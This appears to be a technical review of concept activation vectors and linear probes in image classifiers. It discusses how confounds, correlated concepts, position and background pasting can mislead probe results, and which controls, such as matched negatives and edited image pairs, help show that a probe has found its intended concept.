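Mislabelled positives are usually not a random sample of images. Suppose half the positives are photographs without stripes that came from the same image search as the striped ones, and 90% of each half are outdoor scenes. The stripes weight falls to 0.4, the outdoor weight stays at 0.6, and the cosine drops to 0.55. A noise test with random images can't detect this risk, because random images dilute the concept and the confound equally.

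Contamination can also be invisible to the analyst. Brown and Kvinge found in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that small changes to the concept images, and even plain noise, can alter a concept's reported importance.

### Choosing a dataset to match the network

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the images the network was trained on. To measure this resemblance, they propose keeping the network's activations but resetting its final layer, then retraining that layer on the probe dataset to imitate the network's original predictions. The retrained scene network agreed with the original on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier and a probe dataset of similar bird photographs, agreement was 89.3%.

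The original final layer would score 100% on this test, so the shortfall comes from relearning it on a limited and different set of images. ADE20k scores higher than Pascal, so it seems closer to Places365. But it also has almost twice as many images, which could explain part of the difference. Training on equally large samples would separate the two effects.

The advice to use a probe dataset that resembles the training images makes sense for an analyst who wants to know how a network treats the images it normally receives, although few large collections have concept labels. But a close match doesn't remove confounds. If sofas nearly always appear in living rooms in both the training images and the probe dataset, the "sofa" CAV will still point partly towards living rooms.

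## How can textures, colours or co-occurring objects pass for the concept?

A "sofa" CAV can point towards living rooms for two reasons. The sofa pictures may show living rooms more often than the negatives do, in which case better images solve the problem. Or the network may represent sofas and living rooms in similar ways, because its training images rarely showed one without the other. A picture of a sofa on a beach would still produce activations partly like those for a living room, so better images may not help.

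In the frequency formula, a correlation in the probe dataset changes the weights of the features, while a correlation that the network learned makes their directions overlap. Both cause entanglement, meaning that the CAV for one concept also responds to another.

### Texture close-ups and ordinary photographs

The frame-filling textures in a typical "striped" set differ from ImageNet negatives in much more than stripes. Everything in a texture picture is about equally far away and equally sharp, and the pattern keeps roughly the same scale throughout. ImageNet photographs show things of different sizes at different distances, often with some blur. The two collections may also differ in typical colours and resolution, because researchers built them for different purposes.

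Classifiers pick up such differences easily. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes a network trained to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. With every picture replaced by its average colour, the network was still right 48.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It mainly recognised one collection, whose pictures are darker on average. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) repeats the task with full pictures and attributes the networks' success to traces of image resolution rather than the pictures' content. These collections all hold general-purpose images, so texture close-ups and object photographs should be even easier to tell apart.

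A probe can detect colour and texture even in an untrained network, so an accurate texture probe doesn't prove that the network learned anything about texture. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained probes on two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, that still had their random starting weights. The probes identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On pictures of large letters made up of small ones, they identified shape and texture more than 60% of the time in AlexNet and about 25% of the time in ResNet-50. Guessing would be right 4.3% of the time.

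None of these experiments used CAVs, and direct measurements of how much of a "striped" CAV comes from scale, sharpness or colour are hard to find. One could measure this by training a second probe on the other 46 textures in the Describable Textures Dataset, with the same ImageNet negatives. If the two CAVs had a high cosine similarity, the "striped" CAV would consist largely of what texture pictures have in common.

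### Red and triangle in Elements

Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement with Elements, a set of computer-generated images in which they controlled which features occur together. Each image contains four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. They trained a small network to detect every combination of two or three properties in an image, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted blue squares", which makes 69 classes.

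They trained networks on three versions of this dataset, each linking red and triangle more closely than the last, and compared the CAVs for the two concepts. The last column of the table gives the cosine that the frequency formula predicts if the network represents all colours and shapes as mutually perpendicular directions.

| Version | Which objects appear | Measured similarity of the red and triangle CAVs | Predicted cosine |
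|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Every combination, equally often | No positive similarity | 0 |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive | 0.82 |
| E3 | Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Close to that between CAVs for the same concept | 1 |

The predicted values assume that the network represents red and triangle separately, but they still rise, because the probe images change along with the training images. Nicolson and colleagues filled each "red" positive with four red objects, whose shapes and textures they picked at random from those that occur in the dataset, so in E2 every object in the "red" positives is a triangle.

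If the nine remaining combinations of colour and shape are equally common, 11% of the objects in E2's random negatives are red and 33% are triangles. The "red" CAV then has a weight of 0.89 on red and 0.67 on triangle, and negative weights on the colours and shapes missing from its positives. In E3, the positives for both concepts are pictures of four red triangles, so the two CAVs would match even in an untrained network.

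The experiment therefore shows that correlated concepts get similar CAVs, but not that the network has merged them. In E2 the measured similarity was smaller than the formula predicts. Noise lowers measured cosines. The researchers also used a trained classifier, which can give shape less weight than a difference of averages does, because colour separates these two sets more cleanly.

The same arithmetic offers another explanation for a second finding. CAVs for different colours had negative cosines, and Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the network had built "not blue and not green" into its representation of red. But random negatives that contain all the colours produce negative cosines by themselves, as with the three labels in the lesion study. For $k$ equally common options that exclude one another, the formula gives a cosine between any two CAVs of

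$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, even if the network's own directions for the colours are perpendicular. The negative cosines were indeed closer to zero in a version of Elements with six colours. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of how the network represents colours.

### Did the network use red?

The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and shape. In the E1 network, only the concepts "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for this class across several layers. In the E2 network, "red" had a high score too.

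Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the 5,000 test images, so they consider it unlikely that the network uses red. Their result does rule out a network that needs red to recognise a striped triangle, because many striped triangles in E2 are green or blue.

It doesn't rule out that the network counts red as evidence for striped triangles. In E2, every red striped object is a triangle, whereas only a quarter of green or blue striped objects are triangles if the combinations are equally common. A network that raised its "striped triangles" logit whenever it detected a red striped object would never make a mistake on these images by doing so. It has to detect such objects anyway, because "striped red" is one of its classes. The high score for red could therefore be correct.

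Nicolson and colleagues also measured how strongly the "red" CAV responds to triangle images, using the dot product $f_l(x)\cdot v$, but this check has a similar weakness. Triangle images scored about the same as random images in E1 and higher in E2 and E3. But about a third of the triangles in E2 are red, compared with 11% of all objects, so even a CAV for pure redness would respond more to triangle images. Images with only green and blue triangles would make a fairer test.

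Because the images are synthetic, researchers could test in two ways whether the E2 network uses red. First, they could add red squares, circles and plus signs to the "red" positives. If the TCAV score for red then fell to its level in E1, the probe images were responsible for the higher score. Second, they could give the network a blue striped square and then the same square in red. If the change of colour raised the "striped triangles" logit, the network would be using red. However, the E2 network was not trained on red squares, so its output for one might be unusual.

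### Position

A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the probe images. Nicolson and colleagues made probe datasets in which the striped or red objects appeared only on one side of the image. The resulting CAVs had high spatial norms on that side and near zero elsewhere, so they were barely sensitive to the concept outside it. The researchers couldn't move the stripes in ordinary photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges. The spatial norms were again higher in the visible part.

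To test whether this affects TCAV scores, they trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "striped left" had a high score, but the score for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs. An analyst whose striped pictures all had their stripes on the right could therefore have concluded that stripes don't matter to the class.

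A spatially uneven CAV can also be useful, because comparing the scores for "left" and "right" versions of a concept shows whether the network treats the concept the same way everywhere in the image. In a preliminary test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the two scores also differed, but much less than in a ResNet-50.

Even with an ordinary "striped" set, the norm of each CAV for an ImageNet network varied across spatial positions, and the pattern changed with each draw of negatives. The average over many CAVs was nearly uniform. An uneven pattern in one CAV is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the concept images unless it persists in other draws.

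### Objects that appear together

Flipping or moving images removes position bias fairly easily, but objects that often appear together are harder to separate. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were those for bicycle, road and hedge. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the hedge result to the concept images, many of which show a hedge next to a path or road.

Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV can reveal such associations. Kim and colleagues trained a "CEO" CAV on ImageNet photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which Kim and colleagues relate to the suits and ties a CEO may wear.

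Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes. They trained two networks to recognise blond hair and computed a CAV for each attribute. "Beard" and "necktie", which often appear together in pictures of men, had similar CAVs, and so did "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". Attributes that rarely appear together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had CAVs pointing in roughly opposite directions.

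These are Pattern-CAVs, which are differences of averages, so correlations between the labels enter them directly. Suppose half of all portraits show a beard, half show a necktie, and the two have a correlation of $r$. The frequency formula then gives the "beard" CAV a weight of 1 on beards and $r$ on neckties, and the "necktie" CAV the reverse. If the network represents the two in perpendicular directions, the cosine between the CAVs is

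$$\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 is enough for a cosine of 0.8, although real beards and neckties are rarer than this example assumes.

Erogullari and colleagues then used CAVs for steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its output. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses a portrait and then reconstructs it. When they moved the compressed portrait along the "necktie" CAV, the reconstructed portrait showed a necktie, but the person could also gain a moustache and eyeglasses. An alternative CAV that they had forced to be nearly perpendicular to the others added the necktie with fewer side effects. They show only example pictures, so the evidence doesn't establish how often this happens.

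The moustache could come from the CAV or the autoencoder. Pictures with neckties mostly show men, so the CAV may point partly towards moustaches. The autoencoder was also trained on CelebA, so it may have learned to draw moustaches on people who wear neckties. Training the CAV on men with and without neckties would remove much of the correlation from the probe images. If the moustaches still appeared, the autoencoder would be the more likely cause.

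In another experiment, Erogullari and colleagues created the correlation themselves. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the portraits with blond hair and 0.5% of the others, then added a white box to 50% of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without. As intended, the network learned to use the timestamp. When they removed the timestamp's direction from the network's activations, accuracy improved slightly on pictures with timestamps but fell significantly on clean ones. They attribute this drop to concepts entangled with the timestamp.

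The box gets a weight of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the "timestamp" CAV, but blond hair probably gets a larger one. If 15% of all portraits show blond hair and the probe images come from the altered dataset, then 93% of the portraits with a timestamp show blond hair, compared with 10% of those without. Blond hair would then have a weight of about 0.84. Removing this CAV from the activations would also remove much of what the network needs to recognise blond hair, which could explain the drop on clean pictures.

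### Changing the images but not the network

In both Elements and CelebA, the same correlations appear in the training images and the probe images. To separate their effects, researchers have to change the correlations in one set and keep the other fixed. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues did this in *ICON decomposition* (2026) with photographs of skin lesions, inserting a picture of a microscope lens into some of them.

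The first test used a network trained on images without the lens, and nine sets of photographs in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Scores from two kinds of CAV fluctuated but stayed high. The network was the same throughout, so the rise in the importance assigned by the linear probe must have come from the photographs.

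The percentages are shares of a total over 18 concepts, so the average is 5.6%, and 12% is only about twice that. The true importance of the lens also might not be zero, because a network can react to an object it has never seen. But neither point explains why the probe's score rises with the correlation.

Rane and colleagues then kept the photographs fixed and compared ten networks, trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of their melanoma images. Their own method, ICON, gave the lens almost no importance in the 0% network and up to 43% in the others. Probes and CAVs showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between the 0% and 40% networks, so an analyst using those methods could easily have missed that the 40% network relied on the lens.

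ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. If two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared part to the one with the stronger link to the activations. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention, because correlated data alone cannot show which concept the shared part belongs to. ICON may therefore underestimate the role of a concept that the network uses if a stronger one overlaps with it.

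### How much correlation is too much?

The best direct measurements come from language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They increased the correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, but only in the probes' training sentences. They left the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged. On test sentences, the probes' outputs followed the correct labels about equally closely up to a correlation of 0.5, and less closely beyond that.

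This limit may not apply to images. Trained classifiers can tolerate a fairly strong correlation because they learn from the exceptions, such as positive sentences about other subjects. Mueller and colleagues had a very large number of these exceptions, but image probes are often trained on far fewer. The next table assumes two concepts that each appear in half of 140 images, about the size of the probe datasets in the melanoma study.

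| Correlation | Share of images with only one of the concepts | Number of such images | Cosine between a difference of averages and its own concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 49 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 7 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.71 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a classifier has only seven images from which to learn the difference between the concepts. A probe computed as a difference of averages gives these images no extra weight, so it becomes less accurate as soon as there is any correlation, and adding more images doesn't help.

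Correlations below 0.5 can also do harm if the layer doesn't contain the concept. Rane and colleagues tested this with synthetic images and 90 networks, using some labels that had no influence on the images. When the correlation between these labels and a feature that did affect the networks rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the labels increased 8- to 12-fold. Because the layer contains no information about such a label, the probe can only learn the correlated feature, even if some training images have one without the other.

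Mueller and colleagues' results also make the evidence from steering harder to interpret. They extracted features from the language models with sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in activations without using labels. Most of these features tracked only one concept, but steering with a single feature often changed several concepts. The moustaches and eyeglasses in the CelebA portraits therefore don't prove that the "necktie" CAV itself is mixed, because side effects can also arise in the later steps that turn the altered activations into an output.

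## Can a probe be accurate without having learned the concept?

In the invented "striped" dataset, a probe that ignores stripes can still be 80% accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for the same problem in a real network by training probes for an object on pictures that aren't supposed to contain it.

They started with their 148 standard probes for ResNet50, trained by logistic regression on a late layer. The concepts are Broden objects, such as buildings, dogs and cars, that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the picture.

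### Training a probe on another probe's mistakes

For the concept "horse", the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without a horse and keep the ones it wrongly accepts, until there are 50 of these false positives.
3. Train a second probe with the false positives as its positive set and the original 50 negatives as its negative set.
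4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, with and without horses.

The vector from step 3 is a false-positive CAV. If the standard probe wrongly accepts 19% of horse-free pictures, collecting 50 false positives takes about 260 of them. (The published pseudocode passes the whole pool of horse-free pictures to the second probe. This is presumably a slip, because a probe trained to separate two random sets of horse-free pictures would do no better than guessing.)

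The standard probes were 81% accurate on average, and the false-positive probes 74%. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the standard CAVs of the related concepts "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that help predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

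A probe with no labelled examples of its concept was about as accurate as the best clinical probes in the lesion study. That alone should worry anyone who relies on probe accuracy. But the explanation based on spurious correlations needs more support, because the procedure itself makes the two probes similar.

### How much similarity is built in?

Both probes use the same 50 negatives, so any peculiarities of those pictures affect both CAVs. Suppose all the pictures, positive and negative, are random draws from one collection, so there is no concept to learn. If each CAV is the average positive activation minus the average negative activation, the two CAVs have a cosine of about 0.5. Choosing the second positive set from pictures that the first probe classifies as positive raises the cosine further. If activations vary equally in 400 independent directions, the cosine is about 0.63, slightly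 more than the 0.62 measured for real concepts, even though neither probe has learned a concept.

The real false-positive probes were more accurate than chance, so they must share more than noise, but the cosine doesn't show how much more. Training the second probe on 50 fresh negatives would have removed part of the built-in similarity.

The comparison with "sink" and "toilet" doesn't correct for this. Standard CAVs for different concepts have an average cosine of only 0.09, which suggests that their probes mostly use different negatives. Other pairs of different concepts also have cosines above 0.44, such as "countertop" and "toilet" (0.535) and "towel" and "toilet" (0.502).

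These pairs may be better evidence of learned context than the false-positive CAVs. A towel looks nothing like a toilet, but both are found in bathrooms. The five lowest cosines all pair "sky" with something usually found indoors, and the lowest is −0.374, for "sky" and "toilet". The probes apparently respond in part to the type of room, or to whether the picture was taken indoors. The network may also represent objects from the same room similarly, in which case the probe images only partly explain these cosines.

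Another problem is that the selection step can make a false-positive probe accurate even without a confound. Suppose a layer has a clean "horse" direction, and activations along it follow a bell curve centred at 0 for pictures without a horse and at 1.76 standard deviations for pictures with one. A probe with its threshold halfway between the two centres is 81% accurate. The horse-free pictures it accepts average 1.43, nearly as high as pictures of real horses, because it accepts only pictures that score above its threshold. A second probe trained on these false positives would find the same direction and also be about 81% accurate.

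### What do the false positives show?

One has to look at the pictures to tell these explanations apart. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show examples for three concepts. They think sky is important for the "building" probe, and that the "car" probe associates cars with roads and buildings. In both cases the probe would be using context, as the spurious-correlation account predicts.

The "dog" probe wrongly accepted pictures of other animals. It may have learned features that dogs share with them, such as fur, legs and faces. It would then be a poor tool for studying how the network tells dogs from cats, though it might work for telling dogs from furniture. Calling both this error and the sky example a spurious correlation obscures the fact that fur is part of a dog, while the sky is only part of the background.

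Some false positives may be correct, because many Broden images have no object labels. A photograph from the material collection, for example, could show a sink that nobody labelled. In the edition that *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* counts, 43% of the images come from the material and texture collections, which have no object labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't say whether they left those images out of the negatives.

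Even images with object labels aren't fully reliable. When annotators relabelled some ADE20K images, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times, according to *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016). Most disagreements were about an object's outline, but some were about names, such as whether a large car is a "car" or a "truck". Annotators also missed some objects entirely.

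The selection step increases the proportion of such errors. If 5% of the supposedly horse-free pictures contain an unlabelled horse, and the standard probe correctly classifies 81% of pictures with horses and 81% of pictures without, then 18% of its false positives contain a horse. An analyst could check 50 pictures by eye in a few minutes, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't report how many contain a horse.

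They also tried to clean the standard CAV by subtracting the part it shares with the false-positive CAV:

$$v_{\text{cleaned}}=v_{\text{standard}}-(v_{\text{fp}}\cdot v_{\text{standard}})\,v_{\text{fp}}$$

At a cosine of 0.62, the subtraction removes 38% of the vector's squared length. Synthetic images generated to strongly activate the cleaned "car" vector showed much less vegetation and road than those for the original vector. For "dog", the same subtraction might remove the animal features that a dog probe needs. The evidence is example images, with no accuracy figures for the cleaned vectors.

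### Changing the background

In a more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that don't contain the concept, then measured accuracy again. They call the result hard accuracy. A probe that relies on pasture to detect horses should fail when the pasture is replaced with a kitchen.

They compared several kinds of probe. A segmentation probe learns from outlines of the object, which show where in the picture its output should be high. A mixed probe averages the standard and segmentation vectors. A pooled probe first adds up each channel over all positions, so it can't weight a feature more in one part of the picture than in another.

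| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 27.8 |
| Standard, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 27.7 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 26.9 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 4.3 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 26.2 |

(These are averages over five repetitions, which may be why the standard probes score slightly more than the 81% reported earlier.)

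With new backgrounds, the standard probes were only about five points better than guessing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't explain how they treated the test negatives, which have no object to keep. If the probes still classified 82.9% of these negatives correctly, they recognised only about 27% of the positives and wrongly accepted 17% of the negatives.

The segmentation probes lost far less accuracy, but they had started almost 20 points below the standard probes on ordinary pictures. On altered pictures their hard accuracy was only about four points higher than that of the standard probes, so they were hardly reliable on unusual backgrounds either. The change in order is more telling than the smaller loss, because one would expect the standard probes to stay ahead if pasting had simply made the objects harder for every probe to recognise.

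Hard accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. Training sets the constant $b$ on pictures where the object and its usual surroundings appear together. Without those surroundings, the output for every positive may drop below the threshold, even if it stays higher than the output for most negatives. The AUC, which ignores the threshold, would show whether the probes still separate positives from negatives.

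### How much of the fall comes from the pasting?

Pasted pictures differ from ordinary photographs in their edges as well as their backgrounds. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), which uses pasted objects to train object detectors, describes artefacts along these edges. Its method smooths the edges and shows the detector the same scene with several kinds of blending, so that the detector learns to ignore the artefacts. The probes were not trained this way.

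In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how pasting objects onto new backgrounds affects the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. The network classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.3% when they pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and to 76.3% when the background came from a random class. So 13.9 of the 19.9 points were lost even when the background suited the object. Xiao and colleagues warn that rough edges and traces of the old background can affect such pictures, so they measure reliance on backgrounds by the 6.0-point gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds.

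Careful pasting seems to do less harm. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut out 800 objects and pasted each back into its own photograph. For 18 of 20 image classifiers, the number of correct answers changed by at most 8. On a second set of 800 objects, this was true for 14 of the 20.

This check is lenient, because a badly drawn outline is invisible when the object is pasted back into its original place. A strip of grass left around a horse, for example, only shows when the horse is pasted into a kitchen. But Li also blurred the outlines or trimmed them by a pixel, and the difference in accuracy between unsuitable and random backgrounds barely changed. Edges therefore probably explain little of that difference, at least with outlines as good as these.

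Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report neither a paste-back test nor a test with suitable backgrounds, so it is unknown how many of the 27.8 points come from pasting. The figures from Xiao and colleagues can't be used to estimate this, because they come from a whole network choosing among nine classes, with objects cut out by an automatic method.

Some of the loss may also come from the network rather than the probe. Li's experiment used half of its 40 classifiers to measure how each background affects each object. Their accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. If a network responds less strongly to an airplane in front of a building, an "airplane" probe might fail there even with perfectly chosen probe images. An average over 148 concepts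 doesn't show how much this effect varies from one concept to another.

### Finding the evidence inside the picture

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also asked which parts of a picture lead a probe to its answer. A linear probe's output is a sum, so one can divide it among the positions in the layer's grid. For a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions, the contribution of the position in row $h$ and column $w$ is

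$$\phi_{h,w}=\frac{b}{HW}+\sum_c v_{c,h,w}\,z_{c,h,w}$$

where $z_{c,h,w}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at that position and $v_{c,h,w}$ is the probe's weight for it. The contributions add up exactly to the probe's output. Enlarged to the size of the picture and smoothed, with negative values set to zero, they form a concept localisation map.

On pictures of cars, the standard probe's map was often brightest around the wheels and the road beneath them, while the segmentation probe's map covered the car more evenly. The "building" probe often responded to an upper corner of the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect it detects sky there, as a sign that the picture was taken outdoors. They find the response to a corner odd, since a sky detector should respond to the whole sky.

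They suggest that the network encodes where the corners are. Image networks usually add a border of blank values around their input at each layer, which can reveal position. There may also be a simpler reason. If buildings tend to fill the middle of a picture, sky is most reliably visible in the corners, and a trained classifier gives extra weight to reliable cues. Nicolson and colleagues had already shown that a CAV can depend on where things appear in the probe images.

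Pooled probes responded to the corner much less, which fits the simpler explanation, because they can't give one position its own weight. The remaining response must come from the activations themselves, so the border may also contribute.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues scored the maps by the share of all positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. This segmentation score was 0.161 for standard probes, 0.186 for pooled probes and 0.231 for segmentation probes. Taken at face value, the first score means that 84% of a standard probe's positive contributions lie outside the object.

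That reading is too harsh, because it is hard to call 0.161 low without knowing what share of the picture the object fills. Evidence spread evenly over the picture would give a score equal to that share, and the objects can be small. In a late layer, each position also draws on a large part of the picture, so a position next to a car can carry information about the car. It is therefore safer to use the score to compare probes than to judge a single probe.

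A third measure, augmentation robustness, is even harder to interpret. It tracks how far a change that leaves the concept intact, such as flipping the picture, moves the activations along the CAV, with a score of 1 meaning no movement. Standard probes scored 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds, but these high scores don't show that the probes found their concepts. In a layer with 100,352 activations, a random direction would score about 0.997, because almost any change is nearly perpendicular to it.

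### Do pooling and more images help?

Pooling divides the number of weights by the number of positions. It slightly improved the standard probes' accuracy, hard accuracy and segmentation score. The drop after a change of background barely changed, from 27.8 points to 27.7. So pooling removes a dependence on position, such as the corner response, but not a dependence on what the background contains.

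For the concepts with at least 350 examples, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the size of each training set from 10 to 250 images. Standard and segmentation probes steadily improved in accuracy and hard accuracy as the sets grew. With larger sets, the synthetic images for "dog" showed eyes and snouts more clearly, and those for "car" showed less of the surroundings. Differences of averages did well with few images but didn't improve with more.

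Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to images that are exceptions to a confound, such as horses that aren't on pasture. A trained classifier can learn from these exceptions, but they hardly affect an average. More images help the classifier only if they include more exceptions, so a thousand images of horses on pasture would do little to help it recognize horses elsewhere.

### The dog probes

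The TCAV scores for "dog" suggest that even imperfect probes capture something related to dogs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for all 1,000 ResNet50 classes using several types of "dog" probe. For the more than one hundred classes that are dog breeds, a small step along the CAV raised the network's output for the class about 70% of the time, whichever type of probe they used. Most other classes had scores near 50%, as expected if the "dog" concept doesn't affect them.

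A CAV that represented only lawns or living rooms would probably not favour dog breeds over most other classes. A CAV for animals in general is harder to rule out, because scores also rose for some related classes, such as primates, and some false positives showed other animals. The rise for primates was smaller with pooling, so the pooled probes may be more specific to dogs.

The number of classes that agree overstates the strength of the evidence, because the network probably computes its outputs for different breeds from many of the same features. A single direction could therefore raise dozens of these outputs together by chance. The different types of probe don't provide independent evidence either, since they learned from the same kind of dog pictures. Comparing the rise with the largest one that random CAVs produce for any group of related classes would show how unusual it is.

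Dogs are also a favourable case, because ResNet50 had to learn to tell breeds apart and Li's classifiers recognised dogs almost equally well on every background. The result may not carry over to "countertop" or "sky". Even for dogs, the result depends on the layer, because several late layers showed no clear rise for the dog breeds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment with the concept rather than poor separability, since concepts usually become easier to separate in later layers. An analyst who picked the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore get a worse "dog" vector.

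## Which controls show that a probe has found the intended concept?

No single control can show that a probe has found the intended concept, because each one detects only some of the ways a probe can go wrong. For example, a "striped" probe can pass a significance test over 500 redraws even if it has learned to detect textures that fill the frame rather than stripes. Analysts therefore have to combine several controls, and the ones that take the least work are done before training.

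### State the contrast and use one source

A CAV describes a difference between two sets of images, so the analyst should first write down the intended difference. "Striped" might mean striped rather than plain, or striped rather than patterned in some other way. These contrasts need different negatives, just as "absent" and irregular streaks needed different negatives in the lesion study. Writing down the contrast doesn't detect faults by itself, but the analyst needs it to decide whether "repeating pattern" is a confound or part of the intended concept.

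The concept images and negative images should come from the same source. Pictures from one collection tend to share their resolution, compression and framing, so the probe can't use these to separate the sets. The drawback is the time needed for labelling. If 10% of ImageNet photographs show stripes, an analyst has to look at about 1,200 to find 120 striped ones, which takes 100 minutes at five seconds each. Confounds within the collection can also remain. For example, the striped objects in ImageNet may mostly be animals and clothes, so the probe could detect those instead of stripes.

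At the same time, the analyst should check whether any of the negatives show the concept. Checking 120 pictures takes a few minutes and also gives an estimate of how common the concept is in the rest of the pool. If none of 120 randomly drawn pictures shows stripes, then with 95% confidence at most about 2.5% of the pool does.

### Match the negatives on known confounds

In the invented "striped" set, 108 of the 120 positives are outdoor scenes, so matched negatives would consist of 108 outdoor and 12 indoor scenes without stripes.

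Matching gets harder with each added feature. Five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations, so 120 positives average fewer than four per combination, and some combinations may have no negatives. Rane and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicts people's age from brain scans. They tried to build test sets in which a concept was unrelated to age, but failed for two of the eight concepts. One was employment status, which failed because the youngest age groups included no retired people.

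An analyst who can't collect new negatives can compare like with like inside the existing sets. For a difference of averages, this means computing one difference for outdoor scenes and one for indoor scenes, then averaging the two:

$$v=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^+_{\text{out}}-\mu^-_{\text{out}}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^+_{\text{in}}-\mu^-_{\text{in}}\right)$$

The outdoor component cancels within each bracket, but the estimate is noisier because the indoor difference uses only 12 positives. With 36 outdoor and 84 indoor negatives, the variance is about twice that of the ordinary difference. Drawing matched negatives from a large pool avoids this increase.

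Neither method helps with a confound that nobody has thought of or labelled.

### Make pairs where possible

Image pairs can remove unknown confounds too. The analyst takes a picture without the concept, adds the concept, and averages the change in activations over $n$ pictures:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_l\big(x_i^{\text{with}}\big)-f_l\big(x_i^{\text{without}}\big)\right]$$

Features that the edit leaves unchanged cancel out, as in Pahde and colleagues' timestamp experiment, even if nobody has identified them. The negative images must really lack the concept, so Rane and colleagues removed 795 photographs that already showed a microscope lens from their skin-lesion data before inserting artificial lenses.

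Editing a picture to add the concept introduces a new confound that coincides exactly with the concept, because every "with" picture has been through the editing software and no "without" picture has. Editing both copies helps. For example, an analyst could add stripes to one copy of a picture of a plain shirt and dots in the same colours to the other, so that both contain pasted edges. The pair then contrasts stripes with dots rather than with plain fabric. Edited pairs are practical for marks, colours and some textures. For a concept like "irregular streaks", making a convincing pair may take an expert, and it is hard to say what edit would add "CEO" to a picture.

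### Try the confound on its own

Before trusting a probe's accuracy, the analyst should measure the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the suspected confound. If the confound is scene type, the classifier needs only each picture's outdoor label. For colour, it could use each picture's average colour. For background, it could use photographs with the object covered, although the shape of the cover may reveal the object.

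In the invented set, the outdoor label alone gives 80% accuracy, so a probe with 82% accuracy would be weak evidence for stripes. A probe with 95% accuracy must be using something besides the outdoor label, but its CAV can still contain a large outdoor component, since a classifier can use both cues. The baseline therefore shows how much of the accuracy the confound could explain, but not how large the confound's component in the CAV is.

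Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give this comparison a mathematical form. Let $T$ be the label, $R$ the activations and $c(R)$ a stripped-down version of the activations that keeps only the baseline information. The gain is

$$\text{gain}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the invented set, the label carries one bit. Knowing whether a picture is an outdoor scene supplies 0.30 bits, and also knowing whether it shows stripes brings the total to 0.82, so the gain is about half a bit.

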